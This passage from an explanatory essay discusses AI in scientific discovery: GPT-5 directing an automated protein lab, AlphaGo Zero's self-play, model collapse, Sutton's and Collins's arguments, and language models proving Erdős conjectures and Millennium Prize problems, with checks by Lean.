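A laboratory can also avoid the need for manual skill by using machines. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes connecting GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The aim was to reduce the cost of making proteins with molecular machinery taken out of cells. R&D World reports that GPT-5 analysed the data, proposed explanations and designed experiments. Ginkgo's machines then mixed the liquids, incubated them and measured how brightly the protein glowed, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round.

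The system ran 36,000 experiments in six months, or about 200 a day. The cost of making a standard test protein fell from $698 to $422 per gram, according to SynBioBeta. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports that each litre also yielded 27 per cent more protein. These are the companies' own results, and the cost figures are for one protein. The results don't show how much of the saving was due to GPT-5, since human scientists or ordinary optimisation software might also have done well with 36,000 experiments.

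GPT-5 did not need to know how to handle a pipette, because engineers had built machines that could. Collins accepts that machines can replace somatic knowledge in this way. But a model in such a laboratory can change only what the engineers have made adjustable. If engineers had built an automated laser laboratory from the circuit diagram, it might have had controls for voltage and gas pressure but none for the length of the wire. A model could then have run thousands of experiments without making the laser work.

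Another difficulty, according to Lee, is that people who run experiments gradually develop hunches about what will work, while a model with frozen parameters has only written records of its results. At 100 tokens each, the records of 36,000 experiments would take up 3.6 million tokens, more than three times what Lee says leading models can take in at once. A program could summarise them, but the summary might leave out a pattern that no one had recognised yet. Developers could instead train the model further on the results, which would let it develop something like hunches.

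Ginkgo's machines perform a fixed set of operations. More flexible robots learn from video and demonstrations. In June 2025 Meta released V-JEPA 2, a model that learned from more than a million hours of video to predict how scenes change. Meta then trained it on less than 62 hours of recordings of robot arms that people operated by remote control. In laboratories that were not in its training data, the system picked up unfamiliar objects and moved them to a new place in roughly 65 to 80 per cent of attempts.

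The robot could not have learned this from the video alone, because the video did not include the commands that move a robot arm. The recordings linked commands to movements, and the robot needed surprisingly few of them. Moving an object is much easier than sterile work with living cells, but the result suggests that a robot can learn much of what it needs by watching, and the rest from a modest amount of practice data.

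### Collins on frontier science

Collins's main objection is about communities, so better robots would not remove it. He accepted in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* (September 2026) that computers can make discoveries in what he calls closed spaces, where people have already agreed on the rules or the data. Chess, mathematical problems and protein shapes are among his examples. He also includes molecular biology, because its scientists no longer disagree about the basic entities and how they are related. Ginkgo's protein experiments fit this description well.

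At the frontier of research, scientists still have to decide what to look for and what counts as a result. Collins argues that the ability to make these decisions belongs to groups, as English belongs to the society that speaks it. Members of a group develop new language for unforeseen problems, and newcomers learn it by taking part. Language models learn only from what the group writes down, so they can imitate its members without being members themselves.

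New language means new ideas, not only new names. In 1974 Collins quoted the philosopher Peter Winch, who contrasted discovering a new germ with introducing the idea of a germ, which changed how doctors investigated and treated disease. By that standard, the enzyme system that Anthropic's agents found is like a new germ, a discovery within existing ideas. Evans's survey partly supports Collins, because the models' ideas were weakest in fields where theories were still changing and scientists disagreed about how to interpret their subject. Social scientists were also harsher critics than others, but Evans concluded that their scepticism was justified.

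Even so, Collins mostly describes a lack of access, which people could change. He and Thorne count emails and text messages between colleagues, which are already text, as part of a group's conversation. They concede that a language model could join a group of experts and learn from its talk, as Collins did over 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists. They add that it would still lack a physicist's general apprenticeship, which Collins also lacks. But that apprenticeship is a kind of training, and they suggest that future systems might go through something like it. They also warn that a model learning from everyone's conversations would lose the protection that scientists get from controlling who takes part. The introduction to Collins's article claims that AI can never make a genuine discovery without such involvement, but his own answer to whether machines can reproduce human intelligence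 is "Not yet."

Some frontier questions also need less agreement than others. When Collins studied the TEA laser, no one had to debate whether it worked, because its beam could make the laboratory wall smoke. In 1972 he visited physicists building gravitational-wave detectors. He could not tell which detectors worked, because the physicists were arguing about that themselves. An AI system outside the research community could have found the short wire by trial and error, if it had been able to move the capacitor. It might also have reached the right conclusion about the detectors, but it would still have had to persuade the physicists.

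## AlphaGo Zero and learning from results

Trial and error can replace human advice when a system can make enough attempts and find out which ones worked. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, learned the board game Go this way. It started with the rules and random moves, and used no human games. Three days later it was far stronger than the program that had beaten one of the world's best players.

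In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board than the other. A typical position allows about 250 moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can examine every continuation.

DeepMind's earlier program, AlphaGo, began by imitating people. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network on 30 million positions from an internet Go server to predict the human player's next move. It was right 57 per cent of the time on positions left out of its training. The researchers then had the network play against earlier versions of itself, and trained it to be more likely to play the moves that had led to wins. The improved network won more than 80 per cent of its games against the one that only imitated people.

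AlphaGo combined its networks with a search through possible future moves. It beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. Within the search, the network that imitated people was better at proposing moves than the network that had practised. The researchers thought this was because people choose from a variety of promising moves, while practice had concentrated the other network on a single best one.

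### How self-play works

AlphaGo Zero did without imitation. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a cycle in which the program produces its own training data:

1. The network receives a position and gives a probability for each move, along with an estimate of who will win. At the start its parameters are random, so both are worthless.
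2. A search tries out the more promising moves and the replies to them, using the network to evaluate the positions that result. It runs 1,600 simulations for each move, which takes about 0.4 seconds.
3. The program plays a move that the search favours, then does the same for the other side.
4. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner.
5. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's preferences, and its estimate of the winner comes closer to the actual result.
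6. The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55 per cent, it takes over the production of games. An equally strong network would win that many by luck only about 2 per cent of the time.

The second step is what lets the program learn from a player no better than itself. At each point in a simulation, the search follows the move *a* with the highest value of:

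$$Q(a)+c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1+N(a)}$$

Here *P*(*a*) is the network's probability for the move, *N*(*a*) is the number of simulations that have already tried it, *Q*(*a*) is their average estimated result, and *c* is a constant. The search begins with the moves the network rates most likely, but shifts to others if those turn out badly. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. If the search finds a strong reply to the first, it might try the three moves 400, 1,100 and 100 times, or 25, 69 and 6 per cent of the time. Training then moves the network's probabilities towards these better ones, and the next search starts from there.

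DeepMind ran the process twice, with a larger network the second time:

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 3 days | 40 days |
| Games of self-play | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Opponent | The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol | AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 |
| Match score | 100–0 | 89–11 |

AlphaGo Master used the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and relied on board features that people had chosen by hand. Because of this second difference, its defeat by AlphaGo Zero does not by itself show that the human games did harm.

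The search also matters after training, because much of AlphaGo Zero's strength comes from testing moves during the game rather than from what the network has learned. The network from the second run had a rating of 5,185 with search and only 3,055 without it. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, which did use search, was rated slightly higher than that, at 3,144.

### Worse at predicting people, better at Go

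To compare self-play with imitation, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on human games. It predicted 54.3 per cent of the moves in a collection of professional games, while the self-play network predicted 49.0 per cent. Yet when both networks played with search, the self-play network became the stronger player within its first 24 hours of training.

The network that was better at predicting professionals' moves played worse because the two kinds of training reward different things. When a network finds a better move than the professional did, it scores lower on prediction but improves its position in the game. AlphaGo Zero discovered many of the corner sequences that professionals use, then came to prefer variations that nobody had known. Ladders, long sequences of captures that can run across the whole board, are among the first things human players learn,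 but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in its training.

The comparison does not show that one game of self-play is more instructive than one human game, because the human training games came from amateurs and there were far fewer of them. At 150 moves each, the 4.9 million self-play games contain about 735 million positions, roughly 25 times as many as AlphaGo's human training set. But a system that can produce as many games as it needs has an advantage over one that has to wait for people to play them.

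Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) extended the method beyond Go to chess and shogi in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, calling the new version AlphaZero. DeepMind later applied it to mathematical proofs.

### What Go supplies

AlphaGo Zero started with very little knowledge of Go. Silver and colleagues list the rules, a way of scoring finished games, the layout of the board as a grid, and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing. But the rules of Go provide a lot of information. They specify exactly what follows from each move, so a computer can simulate a game, and they determine who won.

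Few other activities allow so many attempts in so little time. AlphaGo Zero's first run used 1,600 simulations per move, or more than a trillion in total. The automated laboratory that GPT-5 directed would need 68 years, at the rate it achieved, to run 4.9 million experiments, one for each game in that run. At 100 clinical trials a year, the same number of trials would take 49,000 years.

Go also gives a beginner something to learn from at the start, because one player wins even when both place their stones at random. A program made of random tokens, by contrast, almost never works. Picking 20 tokens at random from a list of 100,000 would produce a particular program once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts on average. Even if a trillion different 20-token programs passed the test, the odds of finding one would be only one in 10⁸⁸ per attempt. A model that has learned from human code can start with programs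 that sometimes work and improve from there. For tasks like this, human text may do more to make practice possible than to limit it.

In their announcement *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) hoped that similar techniques would help with other structured problems, such as protein folding and the search for new materials. Eight years later, in an essay with Richard Sutton, Silver acknowledged that systems of this kind had not moved from simulations to open-ended problems in the real world.

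### Training on generated text without a checker

A language model can also produce its own training data by writing text. But text has no equivalent of the score in Go, so unless someone adds a checker, the next model learns from the bad output along with the good. Researchers call the resulting decline "model collapse."

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made model collapse widely known in 2024. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes their set-up as a series of models, each trained on data that the previous one generated, which gradually loses information about the original data.

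Rare cases are the easiest to lose. Suppose a hospital has 100 case reports, one of which describes a rare disease. A model learns the proportions perfectly and writes 100 new reports, each with a 1 per cent chance of describing that disease. The probability that none of them describes it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. If the disease is missing and the next model learns only from the new reports, neither that model nor any later one can recover it. The probability that the disease has vanished rises to about 73 per cent after five generations and 84 per cent after ten. Even a disease with five reports among the original 100 has about a 40 per cent chance of vanishing within ten generations. These losses happen by chance, even though every model learns the proportions in its data perfectly.

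The same thing happens to measurements. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) recounts a proof for data that follow a bell curve. If each generation estimates the curve from the previous generation's samples, the variance shrinks towards zero, until every sample is practically the same. With *n* samples per generation, and variance calculated as the average squared distance from the sample mean, the expected variance after *t* generations is:

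$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2]=\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^t\sigma_0^2$$

With 100 samples per generation, 37 per cent of the original variance remains after 100 generations and less than 1 per cent after 500.

Keeping the original data greatly reduces the damage. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that collapse did not occur when researchers added each generation's output to the real data instead of replacing it. In the hospital example, the original report of the rare disease would remain in the data for every later model, but it could become very hard to find. If ten generations each added 100 reports and none mentioned the disease, the share of reports mentioning it would fall from 1 per cent to 0.09 per cent.

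Researchers still disagree about how well this remedy works. Some studies reviewed in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* found that errors level off, while others concluded that mixing in real data fails to prevent collapse or only delays it. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points to evidence that a model trained on accumulated data can end up worse than one trained only on real data. Some of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) uses a stricter definition, the loss of all information about the original data, and a model can get somewhat worse without reaching that point.

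*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) described collapse as inevitable when models learn only from generated data, and a high enough proportion of real data as critical to preventing it. Developers who train on the web still have real data in the mix, since most pages in Pew's sample showed no signs of AI authorship. The hospital example suggests that their models are more likely to lose knowledge of obscure subjects than to fail altogether.

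Real data can stop a series of models from getting worse, but it does not make them better than the people who wrote the data. A model can average out some human errors, as the chess models did, but it needs a checker to correct errors that most people share.

### Sutton's three parts of discovery

In a June 2026 talk called "AI Creativity and Discovery", Sutton divided discovery into variation, which produces different options; evaluation, which identifies the good ones; and selective retention, which keeps those for further use. According to The Context's *Sutton Says Supervised Generative AI Can't Discover. Half of That Holds* (2026), he concluded that generative AI trained only on examples cannot make genuinely new discoveries because it has no means of evaluation.

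The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports that Sutton illustrated this with an old joke about research that is both novel and good, except that the good parts are not novel and the novel parts are not good. In his view, a language model's good output usually gets its quality from the training text. When the model departs from that text, it may produce something valuable, but it can't evaluate the result, so the idea is lost.

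His three parts are easy to find in AlphaGo Zero and in the translation of Bun:

| | AlphaGo Zero | Agents translating Bun | Model trained on its own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation | Random noise added to the move probabilities | Different attempts to fix an error | Random choice of tokens |
| Evaluation | Search, and the result of the game | The compiler, tests and reviewers | None |
| Selective retention | The network learns from the results, and a better one replaces it | Successful fixes stay in the code | The next model learns from everything |

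Sutton accepts that systems with such additions can make true discoveries, and his examples include AlphaGo, AlphaZero and Claude Code. The Context argues that these examples undermine his verdict on the language-model approach. That seems right for systems as people use them. A language model connected to a compiler has all three parts, and even someone who asks a chatbot for ten ideas and picks the best supplies the evaluation. Sutton's conclusion applies only to a model whose output is never tested.

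AlphaFold, also on his list, fits less well because it learned to predict protein shapes mainly from examples, using structures that scientists had already determined in the laboratory. It made useful predictions about proteins whose structures nobody had measured, so either such predictions don't count as discoveries or imitation can sometimes lead to discoveries.

Sutton's argument is strongest where testing is difficult. The Decoder notes that it is still unclear how far a language model combined with a checker can go beyond programming, games and other clearly testable tasks.

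### The Era of Experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose a way for AI to get feedback on those other tasks. They predict that agents will soon learn mostly from data they generate by acting. These agents would keep learning for years instead of starting afresh with each conversation. They would act through instruments and software as well as dialogue, and might develop ways of reasoning that don't resemble human thought.

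The most important change would be in how developers reward agents. At present, an expert often judges an agent's answer without finding out what happens when someone follows it. Silver and Sutton give the example of a cake recipe, which a person can judge by reading it and guessing whether the cake will be good, or by baking the cake and tasting it. They call a reward based on the taste grounded, because it measures a consequence in the world. When the reward is based on an expert's guess, an agent can't learn a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate.

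Silver and Sutton also imagine training an agent on the thoughts and expert answers of past centuries. An agent trained on the ideas of 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on those of 300 years ago might use Newton's mechanics. People got beyond each way of thinking by testing it against the world. Without such tests, they warn, an agent will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

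Silver and Sutton's examples of grounded rewards include heart rate, exam results and the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. None is as reliable as the score in Go. Resting heart rate falls when someone gets fitter, but some drugs also lower it. Carbon dioxide levels respond slowly to any policy and have many other causes, and nobody can run the same decade again with a different policy. Silver and Sutton suggest letting a neural network combine several measurements into a reward, and adjusting the reward when users are dissatisfied. If users notice the problem, this could correct an agent that lowers heart rates without making people fitter.

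Both men have since started organisations to pursue these ideas. Silver left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* quotes his aim of a system that "self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". According to Exame's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás da startup bilionária de IA* (2026), the company had raised $1.1 billion by April 2026 and was valued at $5.1 billion, without an established product. Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026) reports that it hired six people with the title of cofounder in September. Sutton and Khurram Javed started Oak Lab, and they discuss their work in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

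Investors take the idea seriously, but their money is not evidence that it works. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, Sutton concedes that most reinforcement-learning algorithms still cannot learn continually. Neural networks that keep learning tend to overwrite what they learned earlier or become less able to learn anything new.

Developers of language models have adopted part of the programme by having pretrained models practise on large numbers of automatically built tasks. Patel defended this approach when he interviewed Sutton in September 2025 (*Richard Sutton*), arguing that language models could be a foundation for learning from experience. Sutton disagreed, saying that such models mimic people and don't work out what to do. AlphaGo gives Patel's view some support, since it began by mimicking people and then improved through practice until it could beat Lee Sedol.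 AlphaGo Zero shows that a better program could do without the imitation, but it shows this only for a game in which even random play produces a winner.

### Self-judgement and second-hand feedback

Critics of Sutton's argument can also question whether imitation leaves a model with no way to evaluate work. A model that has read many reviews, corrections and marked essays has learned something about telling good work from bad. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* describes agents that run their own code, find its faults and revise it before returning an answer. Running the code is an outside test, but in the translation of Bun, a second copy of Claude found a memory error just by reading code that the compiler had already accepted.

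Such judgement can help even if it is unreliable. Suppose that a model writes two independent drafts, each correct with probability *p*, and when exactly one is correct it picks that one with probability *j*. Its chosen draft is then correct with probability:

$$p^2+2p(1-p)j$$

If 30 per cent of drafts are correct and a judge chooses between two, the success rate rises to 38 per cent when the judge can pick out a single correct draft 70 per cent of the time, and to 51 per cent when it always can. Choosing at random leaves the rate at 30 per cent. But if the model judges its own drafts and favours its typical mistakes, so that it picks correctly only 40 per cent of the time, the rate falls to 26 per cent. Self-judgement therefore provides some of the evaluation Sutton asks for, but is least reliable when the model shares a mistake with its sources.

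The written record also contains secondhand feedback, since clinical trials, bug reports, accident investigations and game scores all report how someone's attempt turned out. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a reply to Silver and Sutton, agrees that agents need to learn from what happens, but objects that their account neglects how much people learn from others through language. For example, a person can learn that a mushroom is poisonous by reading about it instead of eating it.

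Second-hand results can even correct a mistake that every writer makes. Suppose the physicians all recommend bleeding for fevers, but record that 30 of 100 bled patients died, compared with 20 of 100 who were not bled. A model that compares the deaths has reason to doubt the advice. The comparison is not conclusive, because the physicians may have bled the sickest patients. To find out, someone would have to choose at random whom to bleed, which a model cannot do by rereading the records.

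AlphaGo provides a test of learning from recorded results. Silver and colleagues first trained a network on human games to predict who would win from a given position. It largely memorised the games. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on others, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always giving both players an even chance. This happened because successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result, so millions of positions supplied far fewer independent results. The researchers solved this by generating 30 million games of self-play and taking one position from each. The error on new positions fell to 0.234, almost the same as in training.

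The recorded results were more useful than this failure suggested. For the later comparison with AlphaGo Zero, the researchers trained a better-designed network on human games and gave the results less weight than the moves, which reduced memorisation. Its error in predicting the winners of professional games was 0.207, compared with 0.177 for the self-play network from the three-day run. The researchers write that the human-trained network predicted winners better, but these figures, from their own table, favour self-play. Either way, the human-trained network learned a good deal about winning from games it had not played.

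A program could not learn from human games the result of a move that no one had tried. When AlphaGo Zero found its new corner sequences, no human games showed whether they worked, so it had to play them to find out.

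## Mathematical proofs found by language models

A reader or a computer program can check whether each step of a mathematical proof follows from the ones before, whereas a new move in Go has to be tested in play. A language model can therefore learn mathematics from its large written record and then get reliable feedback on its own attempts at proofs. With these two advantages, language models began in 2026 to settle problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

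OpenAI (2026) announced the first prominent case on 20 May. One of its unreleased models had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős, one of the most prolific mathematicians of the twentieth century. OpenAI had tested the model on a collection of Erdős's problems. It described the model as a general-purpose reasoning model, not trained specifically for mathematics.

### How many points can be one unit apart?

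In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2*n*. A grid gives more pairs if we pick a longer distance that occurs more often, then shrink the grid until that distance equals one.

For example, each point in a grid has four neighbours at distance 1, ignoring the edges. It has eight at distance √5, because we can reach them by going one step along one axis and two along the other. Some distances occur much more often:

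| Squared distance | Prime factors | Neighbours of each point | Pairs among *n* points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 4 | about 2*n* |
| 5 | 5 | 8 | about 4*n* |
| 65 | 5 × 13 | 16 | about 8*n* |
| 1,105 | 5 × 13 × 17 | 32 | about 16*n* |
| 32,045 | 5 × 13 × 17 × 29 | 64 | about 32*n* |

Each new prime doubles the number of neighbours, but the grid must be wide enough to contain the distance. The last row therefore needs far more than 32,045 points, and each new prime is larger than the one before. As a result, the best grids give about *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) pairs, where *C* is a constant, and the exponent falls towards 1 as *n* grows.

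Erdős conjectured that the exponent must fall towards 1 as *n* grows, however the points are arranged. OpenAI's model found arrangements, for infinitely many values of *n*, with at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Its proof gave no value for δ, but Will Sawin of Princeton showed that 0.014 works. The gain is small at ordinary sizes, since *n*^0.014 reaches 10 only when *n* has 72 digits. The best known upper limit, from 1984, is a constant multiple of *n*^(4/3), so the true exponent is still unknown.

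### Fixed primes in a growing number system

We can treat the points of Erdős's grid as the Gaussian integers, the numbers *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. Moving to a neighbour means adding a number of a fixed length. Shrinking the grid makes that length 1, as with (3 + 4*i*)/5. Erdős kept this number system and used more and more primes to get more steps of the right length.

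The model instead kept the primes fixed and enlarged the number system. Adding √5 to the Gaussian integers gives numbers with four parts rather than two, and adding √13 as well gives eight parts. Each number, however many parts it has, is still a single complex number and therefore a point in the plane.

In the Gaussian integers, 101 factors into (10 + *i*)(10 − *i*). In suitable larger systems it splits into more and more factors, which come in mirror-image pairs. Each pair offers a separate choice, so *f* pairs produce a number of unit-length steps that grows exponentially with *f*. The number of points, *N*, grows exponentially too. If each point has on average at least *A^f* neighbours, and there are at most *B^f* points, then:

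$$\text{average neighbours}\;\ge\; A^f=(B^f)^{\log A/\log B}\;\ge\; N^{\log A/\log B}$$

The exponent does not depend on *f*, so it stays the same as the arrangement grows. With made-up values of 2 for *A* and 1,000 for *B*, it would be about 0.1. In Erdős's grid, by contrast, each doubling of the number of neighbours requires multiplying the number of points by a larger prime, so the exponent shrinks.

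The argument works only if *A* is greater than 1. In most sequences of growing number systems, the numbers become too thinly spread for that. The model's proof needed an infinite sequence in which the numbers stay dense enough and the chosen primes keep splitting. Number theorists had already proved that such sequences exist.

### What was new in the proof

In Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, nine mathematicians present a shorter version of the proof that they had checked themselves. They also trace its ingredients:

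| Ingredient | Earlier source |
|---|---|
| Treating the grid as Gaussian integers | Erdős's own construction |
| Producing the unit-length numbers by a counting argument | Similar to work by Ellenberg and Venkatesh |
| Infinite sequences of number systems that stay dense enough | Golod and Shafarevich |
| Making chosen primes split throughout the sequence | Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna |

Other mathematicians had used such sequences to design codes and pack spheres. The new step was to let the number system grow without limit in a problem about points in a plane. This resembles Swanson's fish-oil hypothesis, since few people both worked on the problem and knew the relevant number theory.

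Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, says that to find the proof, a mathematician would have needed to spend a lot of time on the problem, try seriously to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, think other number systems worth exploring, and know the theory of these sequences. If one specialist in ten met each of these four conditions, and the conditions were independent, one in 10,000 would meet them all.

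Sawin explains why even a number theorist might have given up. The natural generalisation uses one larger number system and lets the distances grow. It gives the same bound as Erdős's grid whichever system we choose, so nothing suggests that a sequence of systems would do better. Jacob Tsimerman had tried and failed to build a counterexample from number systems. He had thought of letting the systems grow but found the idea intimidating.

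The nine disagree about how original the result is. Arul Shankar thinks it shows that models can have "original ingenious ideas". Melanie Matchett Wood believes that if a group of suitable experts had looked for a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent studying the model's proof. Bloom calls the construction a natural but highly non-trivial generalisation of Erdős's, and notes that it introduces no powerful new tools for geometry. Tim Gowers was relieved that the model had found a counterexample and not a proof, which he thought would have needed a major new idea. Even so, he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, without hesitation.

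A second system later reached the same central construction. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes running Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the problem for 15 rounds of exploration without internet access, which produced a 22-page draft. The researchers already knew that a counterexample existed, which may have affected how they set up the run, but the draft suggests that the discovery did not depend on one company's model.

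### Erdős Problem 1196

A month earlier, a publicly available model had solved a less famous problem, number 1196 on Bloom's website. It concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers, such as 6, 10 and 15, in which no number divides another. For each number *a* in a primitive set, we calculate 1/(*a* log *a*) and add up the results. Liam Price, an amateur with no advanced training in mathematics, gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro, which proved that if every number in the set is at least *x*, the total can exceed 1 by at most an amount that vanishes as *x* grows.

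In the form mathematicians later gave it, the proof starts from a huge number and repeatedly divides it by a randomly chosen prime or prime power, which produces a path of smaller and smaller numbers. At 12, for example, the chance of dividing by 2 is 28 per cent, the chance of dividing by 4 is also 28 per cent, and the chance of dividing by 3 is 44 per cent. Every number on the path divides the earlier ones, so the path can meet a primitive set at most once. The chances of meeting the set's members therefore add up to at most 1. With these probabilities, the chance of meeting a large number *a* is close to 1/(*a* log *a*), which gives the bound.

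The probabilities come from a standard formula in number theory, which the model applied to a problem where specialists had not used it. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, said that people who had worked on the problem had all taken the same wrong first step.

### How a formal proof checker works

Nine experts could check the unit-distance proof because it was short. For longer arguments, mathematicians increasingly use Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The process has four steps:

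1. Someone writes the statement in Lean, using definitions from a shared library called Mathlib.
2. A person or a model writes the proof, citing earlier theorems or using commands that fill in routine steps.
3. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps.
4. A small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed logical rules. If one step fails, it rejects the proof.

Suppose we want to show that the sum of two even numbers is even. If the numbers are 2*m* and 2*n*, their sum is 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*), which is even. A reader accepts this at once, but a proof in Lean also needs the rule that lets us take out the 2, which is proved in Mathlib. Writing long proofs at this level of detail was "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently, according to *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026), but language models now do much of this writing.

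The kernel does not check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. If someone defined "even" so that every number counted as even, Lean would accept a proof that 3 is even. A program called Comparator guards against such tricks by comparing the submitted statement, and every definition it depends on, with a trusted copy. It also rejects unapproved assumptions and runs the whole proof through the kernel again.

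### Sixty-eight open problems

Announcements of successful proofs don't show how often models fail. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) measured this on 68 open conjectures chosen before testing began. Bloom picked conjectures that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them. Each of five models had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove it in Lean without human help. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

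The researchers also gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets. It solved five of the 68 across all attempts, which together cost over $220,000:

| Problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cheapest success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 |
| 74 | Colouring infinite networks | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 |
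| 126 | Prime factors of sums of pairs | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 |
| 548 | Trees inside networks | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | How many links a network can have without containing a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

These attempts don't give a fair success rate, because the researchers tried some problems more often than others and changed the settings. They tried most of the remaining conjectures repeatedly without success, making 172 attempts on 56 of them. The main test is also biased against the models, because a model may find a correct argument but reach its spending limit while translating it into Lean.

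The solution to Problem 548 is surprisingly simple for a question from 1962. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines, and a tree is a connected graph with no closed loops. Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured that a graph with *n* points and more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 lines contains every tree with *k* points. For example, the conjecture implies that a graph with 10 points and 11 lines contains every tree with 4 points.

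GPT-6 Astra's proof considers every possible ordering of the graph's points. It counts how often the first point in an ordering is joined to a later one. If the graph has *m* lines, the total is exactly 2*m*(*n* − 1)!. The harder part of the proof shows that if some tree with *k* points is missing, the total is at most (*k* − 2)*n*!. Therefore:

$$2m(n-1)!\le (k-2)\,n!\quad\Rightarrow\quad m\le\frac{(k-2)n}{2}$$

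A graph with more lines than this contains all of the trees. The proof uses only counting and induction, which undergraduates learn, but mathematicians had previously proved only special cases.

### The Millennium Prize Problems and OpenAI's manuscripts

AI companies then turned to harder problems and produced longer proofs. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of seven Millennium Prize Problems. One is whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which the prize rules allow.

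About 10,000 agents worked on the successful attempt at once. They used roughly 130 billion output tokens, nearly 800 million for each of the paper's 166 pages. The agents found the mathematics, but OpenAI's staff decided where to concentrate the effort. The staff assigned different versions of the problem to different groups of agents, gave the agents an earlier solution to a related problem, and passed useful findings between groups.

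The training data also raised doubts, as it had with the enzyme system. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on related equations and had kept drafts in OpenAI's coding tool. At first, OpenAI could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. It later said an internal investigation had found that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced the system, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

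Lean accepted OpenAI's formal proof, but Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues found that it does not match the written paper. Hansen still thinks the Lean code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI suggested that its models might have found two different proofs.

In November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, limits how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, with no conventional paper. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 modules and found that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge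 solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities used several independent checkers, so an error would have to get past all of them.

OpenAI had meanwhile released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model in October. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a count of 377 results, most of them from a single prompt. Alpöge, by contrast, had guided Claude for months. The status of the main claims in December 2026 was:

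| Claim | What its makers released | Checks so far |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | Paper and Lean proof | Lean accepts it, and Clay says the problem has "apparently been settled", but its review continues |
| Navier–Stokes without a force, by Buckmaster and Alpöge | 79-page paper, at first without data needed for a key step | No complete outside check reported |
| Yang–Mills theory, existence part only | About a million lines of Lean, with the written proof withheld | A committee of five physicists accepts it |
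| Riemann hypothesis | Lean proof | The Lean and Mathlib communities certify it, but Clay has not decided about the prize |
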